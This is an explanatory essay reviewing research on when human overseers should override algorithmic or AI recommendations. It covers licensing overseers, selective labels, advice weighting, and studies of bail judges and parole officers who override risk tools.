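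A better-informed overseer can make delegation worse. Take a report that the algorithm puts at 60%, and count the harm of a missed case as 7 and that of an unnecessary investigation as 3, which gives the county's 30% threshold. If the county simply investigated, the expected harm would be 1.2. The worker's information is equally likely to move the risk to either of the values in each row:

| Risk after the worker's information | Worker's decision | Expected harm |
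|---|---|---|
| 55% or 65% | Investigates in both cases | 1.20 |
| 45% or 75% | Investigates only at 75% | 1.95 |
| 25% or 95% | Investigates only at 95% | 0.95 |

With weak information, the worker always investigates, as the county would. With somewhat better information, the worker has reason to drop some reports that the county would pursue. Delegation helps only when the information is very good. If the county can choose when to delegate, better information never leaves it worse off, because it can always keep the decision.

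Xu interprets Article 14 of the AI Act as a requirement to delegate every high-risk decision to a human, and shows that such a requirement can lead to worse decisions than having no human involved. This reading is probably too strong, because an organisation could give overseers the power to override while instructing them to follow the AI except in specified circumstances. Xu's result is still a good reason to write such instructions, and to consider what overseers want as well as what they know.

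### Licensing overseers

An organisation could apply the more-than-half test to each overseer and let only those who pass override the AI. It would need about 600 scored overrides per person to have an 80% chance of passing someone who is right 55% of the time and only a 5% chance of passing someone who is right 50% of the time. For someone who is right 60% of the time, it would need about 150. Someone who overrides the AI five times a week would take more than two years to reach 600.

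The more people an organisation tests, the more will pass by luck. Suppose 100 people apply for a licence, of whom 80 are right in 50% of their overrides and 20 are right in 55%. After 600 overrides each, about 4 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 will pass, so a fifth of the licences go to people with no skill. After 150 overrides each, that share rises to more than a third, because about 4 of the 80 still pass but only about 7 of the 20 do. A test strict enough to make even one false pass unlikely would need about 1,700 overrides from each person.

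These false passes do little damage, since overrides that are right half the time leave accuracy unchanged. People who are right less than half the time do harm, but even a fairly short test excludes nearly all of those clearly below that level. Someone who is right 45% of the time has well under a 1% chance of passing after 150 overrides. The main drawback of the short test is that it also excludes about two-thirds of the people who are right 55% of the time, whose overrides would have improved accuracy.

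Shrinkage lets an organisation act sooner. Suppose its staff's overrides are right 47% of the time on average, and individuals' true rates vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 5 points. If someone has been right in 60 of 100 overrides, the best estimate of their true rate is about halfway between 47% and 60%, or 53.5%, so they should get a licence. For someone who has been right in 6 of 10, the estimate is only about 48%, so they should not get one yet. At a 60% success rate, the estimate passes 50% after about 30 overrides.

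Under this policy, someone without a record follows the AI, and the organisation departs from that fixed rule only when the evidence is strong enough. It can treat a learned deferral rule the same way, sending a type of case to humans only if their advantage over the AI on those cases remains after shrinkage. The method depends on knowing roughly how good staff are on average and how much they differ, both of which the organisation can estimate by pooling everyone's records.

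### Licensing by type of case

It may be easier to decide which types of case should allow overrides than which people should be allowed to make them, because each decision can then draw on many people's records. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing products from particular stores, and its merchants could overrule these recommendations. For about 4,400 products, the company randomly chose some stores to follow the software and let the others follow the merchants.

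Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But they raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Chen and colleagues point out that the growing products had little sales history. The merchants' knowledge was probably most useful where the software had the least data.

The company could turn this result into a fixed rule, under which merchants decide about growing products and the software decides about everything else. It wouldn't need to know which merchants were best or what they knew. If it had looked only at the average, it would have had reason to abolish overrides, and doing so would have lost the gains on growing products. Other companies would need to test the rule before adopting it, since their software may handle new products better.

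### Outcomes nobody sees

Scoring overrides is harder when the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, a problem known as *selective labels*. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If an officer refuses a loan that the AI recommended, nobody finds out whether the officer was right, so the bank can score only the overrides that approve loans. Those scores may not show how good the officer's refusals are, because someone who is good at spotting reliable borrowers may not be good at spotting unreliable ones.

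Selective labels can also mislead the AI. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 30 of them would default. An officer learns something in interviews that is not in the files and refuses 50 applicants, 25 of whom would have defaulted. Of the 50 who get loans, 5 default. An AI trained on these loans would estimate the risk for such a file at 10% instead of 30%, and the error would be larger if the officer had better private information. The AI might then recommend lending to everyone with that file, and the officer's refusals would look like overrides of a well-tested model.

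The surest remedy is to decide some cases at random. The bank could lend to a random tenth of the applicants the officer wants to refuse. About half of those loans would default, and over time the bank would learn from the results how skilled the officer is and how wrong the AI's estimate is. The bank would lose money on these loans, and in courts and hospitals this kind of experiment may be unethical.

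The car parts retailer had a similar problem, because a store that removes a product never learns how many units it would have sold. Its experiment solved this by comparing stores that removed the product with stores randomly assigned to let the merchant keep it. Random assignment was also much less troubling there, since the worst outcome was some unsold stock.

### When the AI changes

A new version of the AI can turn good overrides into bad ones. In the earlier example, the AI misses a fact in 10% of cases, and a human overrides it in 80% of those cases and 5% of the others. The overrides reduce the squared error from 10 to about 5.1. If a new version correctly accounts for the fact in eight out of ten cases where it is present, the AI's error when working alone falls to 2. But if the human continues to override whenever they notice the fact, the error is about 3.5. The human notices the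 fact as often as before, but the AI has usually accounted for it already.

Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* describes a similar case in pricing, in which a company let its sales staff depart from its list prices. Further analysis suggested that if the company had used the data behind its list prices to set a separate price for each market, profits could have been up to 27% higher than they were with local discretion. The staff may have been making up for crude central pricing as well as using local knowledge, and better central pricing would have removed part of the reason for letting them override it.

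Fixed rules can go out of date as well, so a hospital should review its list of permitted facts whenever it installs a new version of the AI. If it uses a learned policy and has stored the AI's inputs, it may not have to start its record again, because it can run the new version on old cases and compare its answers with the staff's judgments and the outcomes. This works best if staff recorded their judgments before they saw the old version's answers, which would otherwise have influenced them.

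The human overseers also change, as staff gain experience or leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers policies that keep learning as the experts available to them change.

### Where to spend human effort

Staff rarely have time to examine every case for facts the AI has missed. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied how to use limited human effort when a judgment has several parts. They tested this on peer reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and rigour of evidence. The researchers then used a selection rule to choose a few aspects on which to add human ratings, and fed all the ratings into a statistical model to predict the reviewers' average score.

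When the relationships are linear, the value of asking a human about one aspect is

(weight of the aspect in the final score)² × (variance of the human's rating that the AI's ratings can't predict)

The variance term measures how much the human's rating adds to what the AI has already provided, and the weight measures how much that addition matters. Suppose clarity has a weight of 1 and an unpredictable variance of 0.5, while originality has a weight of 2 and an unpredictable variance of 0.2. Multiplying each variance by the square of its weight gives 0.5 for clarity and 0.8 for originality, so the human should rate originality, even though the AI predicts it better. In the experiments, rules based on this formula did better than asking humans about the aspects where they were most likely to disagree with the AI.

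Predictions of the score from the AI's ratings alone were off by about 0.7 points on average. Adding the human rating for one well-chosen aspect reduced the average error to below 0.55. When either of two OpenAI models supplied the AI ratings, two or three of the ten human ratings predicted the score about as well as all ten did. With a less accurate Google model, it took four or five.

The experiment probably overstates the value of human input. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human ratings from finished reviews rather than asking reviewers directly, and the score they were predicting came from the same reviews. A reviewer's opinion of a paper's originality will help predict that reviewer's overall score whether or not the opinion is correct.

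Tan and colleagues also compared asking about the same aspects of every paper with choosing the aspects for each paper based on the AI's ratings. Choosing for each paper did worse, although in principle it should do at least as well, for the same reason that fitted weights should match equal ones. With one of the OpenAI models, the average error was 0.544 points when aspects were chosen for each paper and 0.524 when they were the same for all. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to estimation error, since even 3,408 papers were too few to learn which aspects to ask about for each paper.

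## How people weigh an AI's judgment against what they know

Licences and lists of permitted facts determine who may override an AI and when. Within those limits, an overseer must still decide in each case how far to move from the AI's answer, usually without calculating anything. Experiments suggest that people tend to move about as far when they know nothing the AI lacks as when they know something important that it lacks.

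Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use the term *naive advice weighting* for a habit in which people make their own prediction, look at the algorithm's, and settle the same fraction of the way between the two every time.

### The value of private information in a single case

Balakrishnan and colleagues define the value of private information in a case as the expected outcome, given everything the person and the algorithm know, minus the algorithm's prediction. The best forecast is therefore always the algorithm's prediction plus this value. The shop manager's knowledge of the street festival, which should add 20 units to the algorithm's forecast of 100, is worth 20. The manager's private information is worth nothing in an ordinary week, and it may be worth −15 if the council is digging up the road outside.

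A naive advice weighter instead predicts

*w* × (algorithm's prediction) + (1 − *w*) × (own prediction)

with the same *w* for every case. Write *v* for the value of the private information and *e* for the error in the person's own prediction, both measured in units sold. The final prediction then misses the expected outcome by

(1 − *w*)*e* − *wv*

So the person loses a share *w* of what they know and keeps a share 1 − *w* of their own forecasting errors. Suppose the manager gives the algorithm half the weight and tends to forecast 8 units too many, while the algorithm forecasts 100 in both weeks. In the festival week, the manager's own forecast is 128 and they settle on 114, when the best answer is 120. In an ordinary week, their own forecast is 108 and they settle on 104, when the best answer is 100. Half the weight was too little for the algorithm in the ordinary week and too much in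 the festival week, when the manager had information it lacked.

### The demand-forecasting experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict the demand for 20 products, with an algorithm's prediction available for each one. The algorithm used one feature of the products and ignored another that participants could see, so the ignored feature was their private information. This information was of little use for every product in one group of participants, very useful for every product in a second group, and a mixture of the two in a third.

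Giving the algorithm a constant weight does fairly little harm when private information is always worth about the same. People who never know much can stay close to the algorithm, and people who always know a lot can stay close to their own predictions. In the mixed group, the value of private information varied by product, so participants needed to keep changing the weight, but they mostly didn't. They followed the algorithm too much for the products where their information was valuable and too little for the others, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

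General distrust of algorithms can't explain these results. A distrustful person would follow the algorithm too little for both kinds of product, but the mixed group followed it too little in some cases and too much in others.

Private information was easier to notice in the experiment than in most workplaces, because participants were shown it for every product, whereas a nurse has to spot the catheter before taking it into account. But the participants had no experience of selling these products, and a buyer who has been through ten street festivals may have learned when to depart from the forecast.

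### Why "trust the AI more" does not help

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when a company tells a naive advice weighter to trust the AI more. For half of the products, the algorithm's prediction is already the best possible. For the other half, the person has private information that moves the best possible forecast 20 units above or below the algorithm's prediction. The person's own predictions are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 units. The table gives the squared error relative to the best possible forecast.

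| Weight on the algorithm | Ordinary products | Products with private information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 64 | 80 | 72 |
| Always 33% | 44 | 89 | 67 |
| Always 60% | 16 | 160 | 88 |
| 100% for ordinary products, 20% for the others | 0 | 80 | 40 |

A person who gives the algorithm a constant weight of 20% has an average error of 72. Learning to trust it a little more reduces the error to 67, the lowest that any constant weight can achieve in this example. If training raises the weight to 60%, the error is higher than it was at 20%. Varying the weight from case to case reduces the error to 40. Advice about trust can't achieve this because it only raises or lowers the constant weight.

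Such advice can also appear to work. If only one product in ten comes with private information, the best constant weight on the AI's judgment is about 71%. Raising someone's weight from 20% to that level cuts their average squared error from about 66 to 29, but increases it from 80 to 212 on the products they have private information about. A company that checked only the average could easily miss that its staff had almost stopped acting on their most useful information.

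Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overrated the precision of their own judgment than because they underrated the AI. Telling people how accurate the AI is may therefore not address the main cause of the problem.

### Listing the AI's inputs

People can't tell which of their information the AI lacks unless they know what it uses. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them. This *feature transparency* reduced prediction error by 25%. It is easy to provide, because a company can list a model's inputs even when nobody can explain its calculations.

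A third experiment tried to stop people from averaging two predictions altogether and steer them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. This figure and the earlier one come from different experiments, so the nine-point gap between them isn't a good estimate of how much better this method is.

The method resembles the adjustment question that Ibrahim and colleagues tested earlier, except that the person now makes the final prediction instead of giving the algorithm an input. In the example above, a person who made no adjustment for ordinary products and judged the effect of their private information to within 5 units would have an average squared error of 12.5, compared with 40 for someone who varied the weight perfectly.

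Both remedies are harder to apply in a hospital than in an experiment with two features. A clinical risk score may have dozens of inputs, and an observation that isn't an input can still overlap with one, as breathlessness does with blood oxygen. When a language model has read the whole chart, the hospital can list the documents the model read but not the sentences that affected its answer.

People make a similar mistake when a case is unlike those the AI was trained on. They should adjust the AI's predictions more for these cases than for ordinary ones, but *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that they adjust the two kinds too similarly. Combining a warning on unusual cases with an endorsement on ordinary ones reduced the distance between people's predictions and the best possible ones by 49%. The interventions also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. This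 approach requires software that can recognise an unusual case, which is easier when a recorded input has a strange value than when the unusual fact was never recorded.

### Discounting other people's opinions

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before much of it came from software. They usually measure the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A manager who first forecasts 128 units, sees a forecast of 100 and settles on 121 has moved 7 of a possible 28 units, a weight of 25%.

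People generally give too little weight to advice, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore ran six experiments in which people made numerical estimates and forecasts. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. But professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. That is a bad sign for organisations that use experts as overseers, although professionals may have more private information in their own field than they had in these tasks.

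People seem to discount an AI's judgment partly because they value information more when they have gathered it themselves. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon and colleagues (2026) had people in Chennai guess what fraction of the balls in an urn were red. Participants drew some balls themselves and learned what a partner had drawn. The partner's draws were as informative as their own, but their guesses responded much less to them. A clinician who examines a patient and then reads an AI's estimate is in a similar position, so part of the weight they give the examination may come from the effort of doing it.

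Forming an opinion first also makes advice harder to use. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) compared people who could make their own estimates before seeing other people's with "blindfolded" participants, who had only the others' opinions. The blindfolded participants were more accurate in all three studies, because they weighed the opinions without favouring any of them. They were also less confident and didn't realise they were more accurate.

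It would be a mistake to blindfold an overseer in this way, since the overseer's job is to look at the case. The participants in Yaniv and colleagues' studies lost little by not forming a view, because they had no special knowledge to contribute. A nurse who never examined the patient would avoid adding noise but would also miss the catheter. Asking the nurse only to adjust the AI's estimate keeps much of the benefit of the blindfold, because the nurse still looks at the patient but does not produce a rival estimate to defend.

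### Averaging and choosing

You can use someone else's estimate by averaging it with your own or by choosing whichever of the two you think is better. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, showed that the better strategy depends on how likely you are to identify the more accurate judge, how much the two judges differ in accuracy, and how far their errors overlap. Averaging was better across a wide range of ordinary conditions. People preferred to choose, but most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

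The hospital example shows why choosing one judgment so often does worse than averaging the two. If the AI's and the nurse's errors are uncorrelated, an equal average has a squared error of 0.81, compared with 1 for someone who always picks the more accurate party. At a correlation of 0.5, the average's squared error is 1.19, and choosing is better only for someone who picks the more accurate party more than 85% of the time.

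Soll and Larrick recommend equal averaging in many situations, which appears to contradict Balakrishnan and colleagues, since equal averaging is naive advice weighting with *w* fixed at 50%. The situations differ in what people can tell about a case before they know the outcome. Two people guessing the same quantity from general knowledge have little evidence of who is closer, so trusting one of them completely is often unwise. A manager who knows about a festival this week has a clear reason to depart from the forecast, but only for this week. A constant weight is sensible until people have a reliable sign of when they know more, and feature transparency helps by providing one.

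Soll and Larrick also showed that average weights can mislead. If someone keeps their own answer in seven cases and adopts the adviser's in three, their weight of advice averages 30%, even though they never combined the two opinions. An organisation that finds an average weight of 30% in its records should therefore look at individual cases before deciding how its overseers are using advice.

### How following the AI looks to other people

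Overseers may also override an AI that they know is probably right, to avoid looking less skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) explains how this could be rational for the overseer. In the model, low-skill workers have worse information than the algorithm and should always follow it, while high-skill workers have better information and should sometimes override it. Overriding is therefore a sign of skill, so low-skill workers also override to look better informed than they are.

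Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people change how much they use an AI when an evaluator can see them using it. Almog hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise images for half an hour. They gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then switch. They earned $10, and 30% would be invited back at double the pay, based partly on ratings from a human resources specialist. For some workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

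When their reliance on the AI was visible, workers switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was not, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They lost about six correct answers for every ten recommendations they no longer adopted. They spent two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. These overrides did not come from private information or from a difference in goals that the employer would endorse.

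Almog tried to reassure another group by telling them that the specialist knew all the candidates had strong records on the platform, but they avoided the AI just as the others had. Workers seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. At the end of the job, they could choose whether public feedback on their profile would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average.

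Their fears had some basis. When Almog rehired workers to evaluate one another, they marked people down for using the AI, even though their pay depended only on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. Adopting three more recommendations counted slightly more against a worker than giving one wrong answer. The next job came with the same AI, so final accuracy mattered most, though an evaluator could reasonably see a low switching rate as a sign of skill.

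A manager who circulates each doctor's override rate may get more overrides without getting more of the information the AI lacks. Reporting how often each doctor's overrides were right would be safer, as long as each doctor has made enough of them for the rate to be reliable.

### Choosing what to show the overseer

If people give the AI's answer the same weight in every case, an organisation can instead control when they see it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, studied a system that decides case by case whether to show a person extra information, such as an AI's prediction. For a case with known features *x*, the value of showing it is

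VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

where *r*₀ is the expected error of a person who decides without the information and *r*₁ that of a person who has it. The best policy shows the information where this value is positive, starting with the highest values if there is a limit on how often it can be shown.

Suppose people sorting emails misjudge 30% of messages from strangers without the AI's prediction and 20% with it. For messages from colleagues, whose habits they know, they misjudge 10% without it and 14% with it. The system should show the prediction only for messages from strangers, because for messages from colleagues it leads people to give too little weight to what they know about the sender.

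To learn such a policy, an organisation needs past cases that different people have judged with and without the information. Giacchetta and colleagues proved that a learned policy can do worse than never showing the information, but only by a limited amount that grows with the errors in its estimates. On benchmark data, showing information selectively beat both always showing it and never showing it. In their two studies with people, the policy's choices were better than people's own requests for information in one task and about as good in the other. Participants may have followed advice less when it arrived automatically than when they had asked for it.

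An AI can also tailor its recommendations to the person who will receive them. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had people make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. The most effective advice came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone, a result called complementarity. To build such a system from past decisions, developers should train it on where people go wrong as well as on which applicants turn out well.

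People can make better decisions when an AI gives them less detail. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) showed loan specialists only whether an AI's risk score was above or below a threshold derived from theory. The specialists made better decisions than they did with the full score or with no AI. For example, suppose an officer should refuse a loan when the risk is above 60%, but moves only halfway from 50% to the AI's estimate. If the AI gives a risk of 65%, the officer believes 57.5% and lends. If the AI gives only "above 60%", and such applicants have an average risk of 80%, the officer believes 65% and refuses. Less detail could hurt an officer with strong private information, who needs to know whether the AI's estimate was 61% or 95%. Hoong and Dreyfuss found that loan officers differed considerably and that tailoring the threshold to each officer could improve results further as their records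 grew.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose an algorithm that highlights a few facts about a case instead of giving a verdict. The person then combines these facts with whatever else they know. Unlike a summary written by a language model, the highlighted facts come straight from the file, so they are as accurate as the file, but the choice of facts can still mislead. A "naive" reader takes the highlighted facts at face value, while a "sophisticated" one also considers why the algorithm chose them. A method that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Guo and Spiess recommend designing the method for naive readers, which also makes it much easier to compute.

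A simulation used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul to test how the choice of facts to highlight affects a reader's estimate of a home's price. Highlighting up to ten facts chosen for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half, compared with showing the same ten for every home. It also beat showing all 43 facts other than the price. The algorithm sees everything about a home, including its price, so it can leave out a fact that would push the reader's estimate the wrong way. An AI that doesn't know the answer can't do this as reliably.

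Showing people an AI's output may also add little once an organisation has decided which cases to give them. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study, the best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing up the cases rather than from showing people the prediction.

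## Overrides by judges and parole officers

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to hold before trial and how closely to supervise people after prison. Judges and officers can overrule the scores and often do. The courts record the recommendation and the decision, and arrest records show much of what happened next. Researchers can therefore compare overrides with their outcomes.

### Sixty-two bail judges

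Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, but judges could disagree about how much risk to accept.

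The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. The report also gave the judges plenty of potentially useful information that the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and whether a pretrial officer considered the defendant a threat to others. The judges usually decided from the report alone, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

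### Comparison at equal release rates

A judge can have a low rate of misconduct among released defendants just by detaining a lot of people. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, of whom 14% go on to commit misconduct, while the tool recommends releasing 85%, of whom 15% would. The judge's rate is slightly lower, but the judge also releases fewer people. If the tool released only 70%, starting with the lowest risk scores, perhaps 12% of them would commit misconduct. That is two percentage points below the judge's rate, so the judge is worse than the tool at choosing whom to release.

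Angelova and colleagues made this comparison for every judge, at that judge's own release rate. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking of defendants, and overrides it only to release more or fewer, has the same misconduct rate as the tool. Any gap comes from ranking defendants differently, so the method separates skill at prediction from willingness to take risks.

The comparison requires knowing what the tool's choices would have led to, including for defendants whom judges detained. The researchers used the court's rota to get around this selective labels problem. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, judges were assigned almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results show roughly how risky that whole group was. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their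 release rate, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing. They repeated this at other cut-offs to estimate how the tool would have done at each judge's release rate.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The other 10% beat the tool. The published version (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) reports the same split. Following the tool at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

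### How far to trust the estimates

The method's weak point is extending the straight line to 100%, because even lenient judges detain a few people. If those few are unusually dangerous, the whole group will look safer than it is, and the tool will look better than it is. When Angelova and colleagues dropped the random assignment and made no assumption about whether each detained defendant would have committed misconduct, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%. When they instead extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. This approach works because, at lower risk scores, at least one judge usually released everybody.

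The evidence that most judges did worse than random release is much weaker than the evidence that most did worse than the tool. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half. The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. But the second figure has a standard error of one point, so most of that gap could be chance.

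Judges' priorities among kinds of misconduct don't seem to explain the results. A judge who cares mainly about violence could look unskilled if most misconduct consists of missed court dates, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. Racial fairness doesn't explain the results either, because judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release.

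Judges' skill seems to last. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose early record predicted a result one point worse than the tool's had a result about 0.7 points worse than the tool's in the later half. But the estimates for individuals were too noisy to identify the best 10% of judges reliably, for the same reasons that make licensing overseers slow.

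### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues had to use a loose test to compare good and bad overriders. Their "high-skill" group includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, so some of its members probably did worse. The group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

High-skill and low-skill judges used the information they shared with the tool in almost the same way. They overrode the tool about equally often, at the same risk scores and for similar defendants. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the tool's inputs. The two imitations had nearly identical misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the tool's. The real high-skill judges did better than their imitation, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Since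 the imitations lacked only the judges' private information and noise, this suggests that the high-skill judges' decisions reflected more private information and the low-skill judges' decisions reflected more noise.

Some of the noise was easy to find. Low-skill judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. They also overreacted after a hearing for somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the drop was concentrated among non-white defendants, and release rates were back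 to normal by the fourth shift.

What the high-skill judges knew is less clear. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. But when the researchers extracted what private information they could from the reports and added it to their imitations, it explained little of either group's performance. That is puzzling if judges mostly decided from those reports. The high-skill judges may have combined facts in ways the model missed, or used details that the researchers didn't code. Luck must also explain part of the difference between the groups, because the judges were sorted by their results, but it can't explain all of it, because some differences between judges lasted.

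A career in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that predicted skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Neither years of experience nor how often a judge overrode the tool had a detectable relationship with skill. A court that discouraged all overrides would therefore restrain its best judges as much as its worst.

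### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Results for the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool based on age and criminal history, were less favourable in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a written promise. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in a random half of the cases.

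The trial also faced the problem of selective labels, which randomisation partly solved. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people, and the same number in each would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases 560 of these people without bail in one half and 580 in the other, the second half has 20 fewer cases of unnecessary bail. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many people in either half would stay out of trouble.

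The study found no significant difference between the judge alone and the judge with the tool. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not detectably reduce either kind of error.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits on how it would have done. These limits were tight enough to show that the tool would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw its advice. The tool and the judge generally did not differ clearly in how many people they would have released who went on to offend. For new crimes, the judge alone did better than the tool if one unnecessary bail order does at least 1.78 times as much harm as one release that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, it was unclear which was better. In the 2024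 preprint, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes.

The language model Llama 3, given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judge. It is far weaker than current models, so this result is little evidence of how a newer one would do.

### Why the two studies disagree

The judges in the two places overrode their tools at similar rates, so the different conclusions must have another cause. When the Dane County judge saw the recommendations, they rejected 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for release, compared with 54% and 12% of the equivalent recommendations in the mid-Atlantic city.

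Much of the difference could come from the release rate. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool at its own cut-off, so recommending bail more often than the judge counted against it. Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off to match each judge's release rate. The same tool can fail the first test and pass the second. In an invented example, 25 of 100 people would commit a new crime if released without bail.

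| Who decides | People given bail | Unnecessary bail | Released and reoffended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 35 | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

At its own cut-off, the tool makes as many errors as the judge, and it is worse if unnecessary bail is the more harmful error. With the cut-off set to match the judge's release rate, it makes fewer errors of both kinds. A county with such a tool should therefore change the cut-off before concluding that its judges are better at prediction. The Wisconsin results are compatible with the real tool also making fewer errors of both kinds at the judges' release rate, but they do not show whether it would.

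The studies also differ in how they define decisions and outcomes. In Wisconsin, the decision was whether to require cash bail, and some people paid it and went home. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues counted people who paid bail as released. They also combined missed court dates and new arrests into one outcome, while Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed each separately. This second difference probably matters less, because Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they separated the outcomes.

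The tools may also have differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool for its own defendants and updated it several times. The Public Safety Assessment is a standard product used in more than 40 counties, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). A judge may find it easier to make better decisions than a tool designed for general use. The mid-Atlantic results are also an average over 62 judges who varied greatly, so a county with a few good judges could have quite different results.

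Angelova and colleagues give a point estimate of how the tool would have done, but it depends on their extrapolation being right. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid that assumption but can give only a range. Their data were also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and they present the results as an illustration of their method. The trial is good evidence against letting this tool set bail at its current cut-off, but much weaker evidence that the judge predicts better than the tool does.

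### Overrides of supervision levels

Parole and probation officers also override risk tools, mostly to raise the risk level. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) uses the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the tool's risk level for 15.4% of them, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

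Studies elsewhere have found similar results. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight risk tools for adults and young people. In the studies that separately analysed people whose ratings were overridden, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over guessing.

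The AUC can make overrides look worse than they are, though. It compares overridden people only with one another, while an officer who raises someone's level judges that person to be riskier than others with the same score. Suppose officers correctly identify 100 dangerous people with a range of low and middling scores and move them all to the top level. These 100 people now have the same level, so the AUC among them is 0.5, however good the officers' judgment was.

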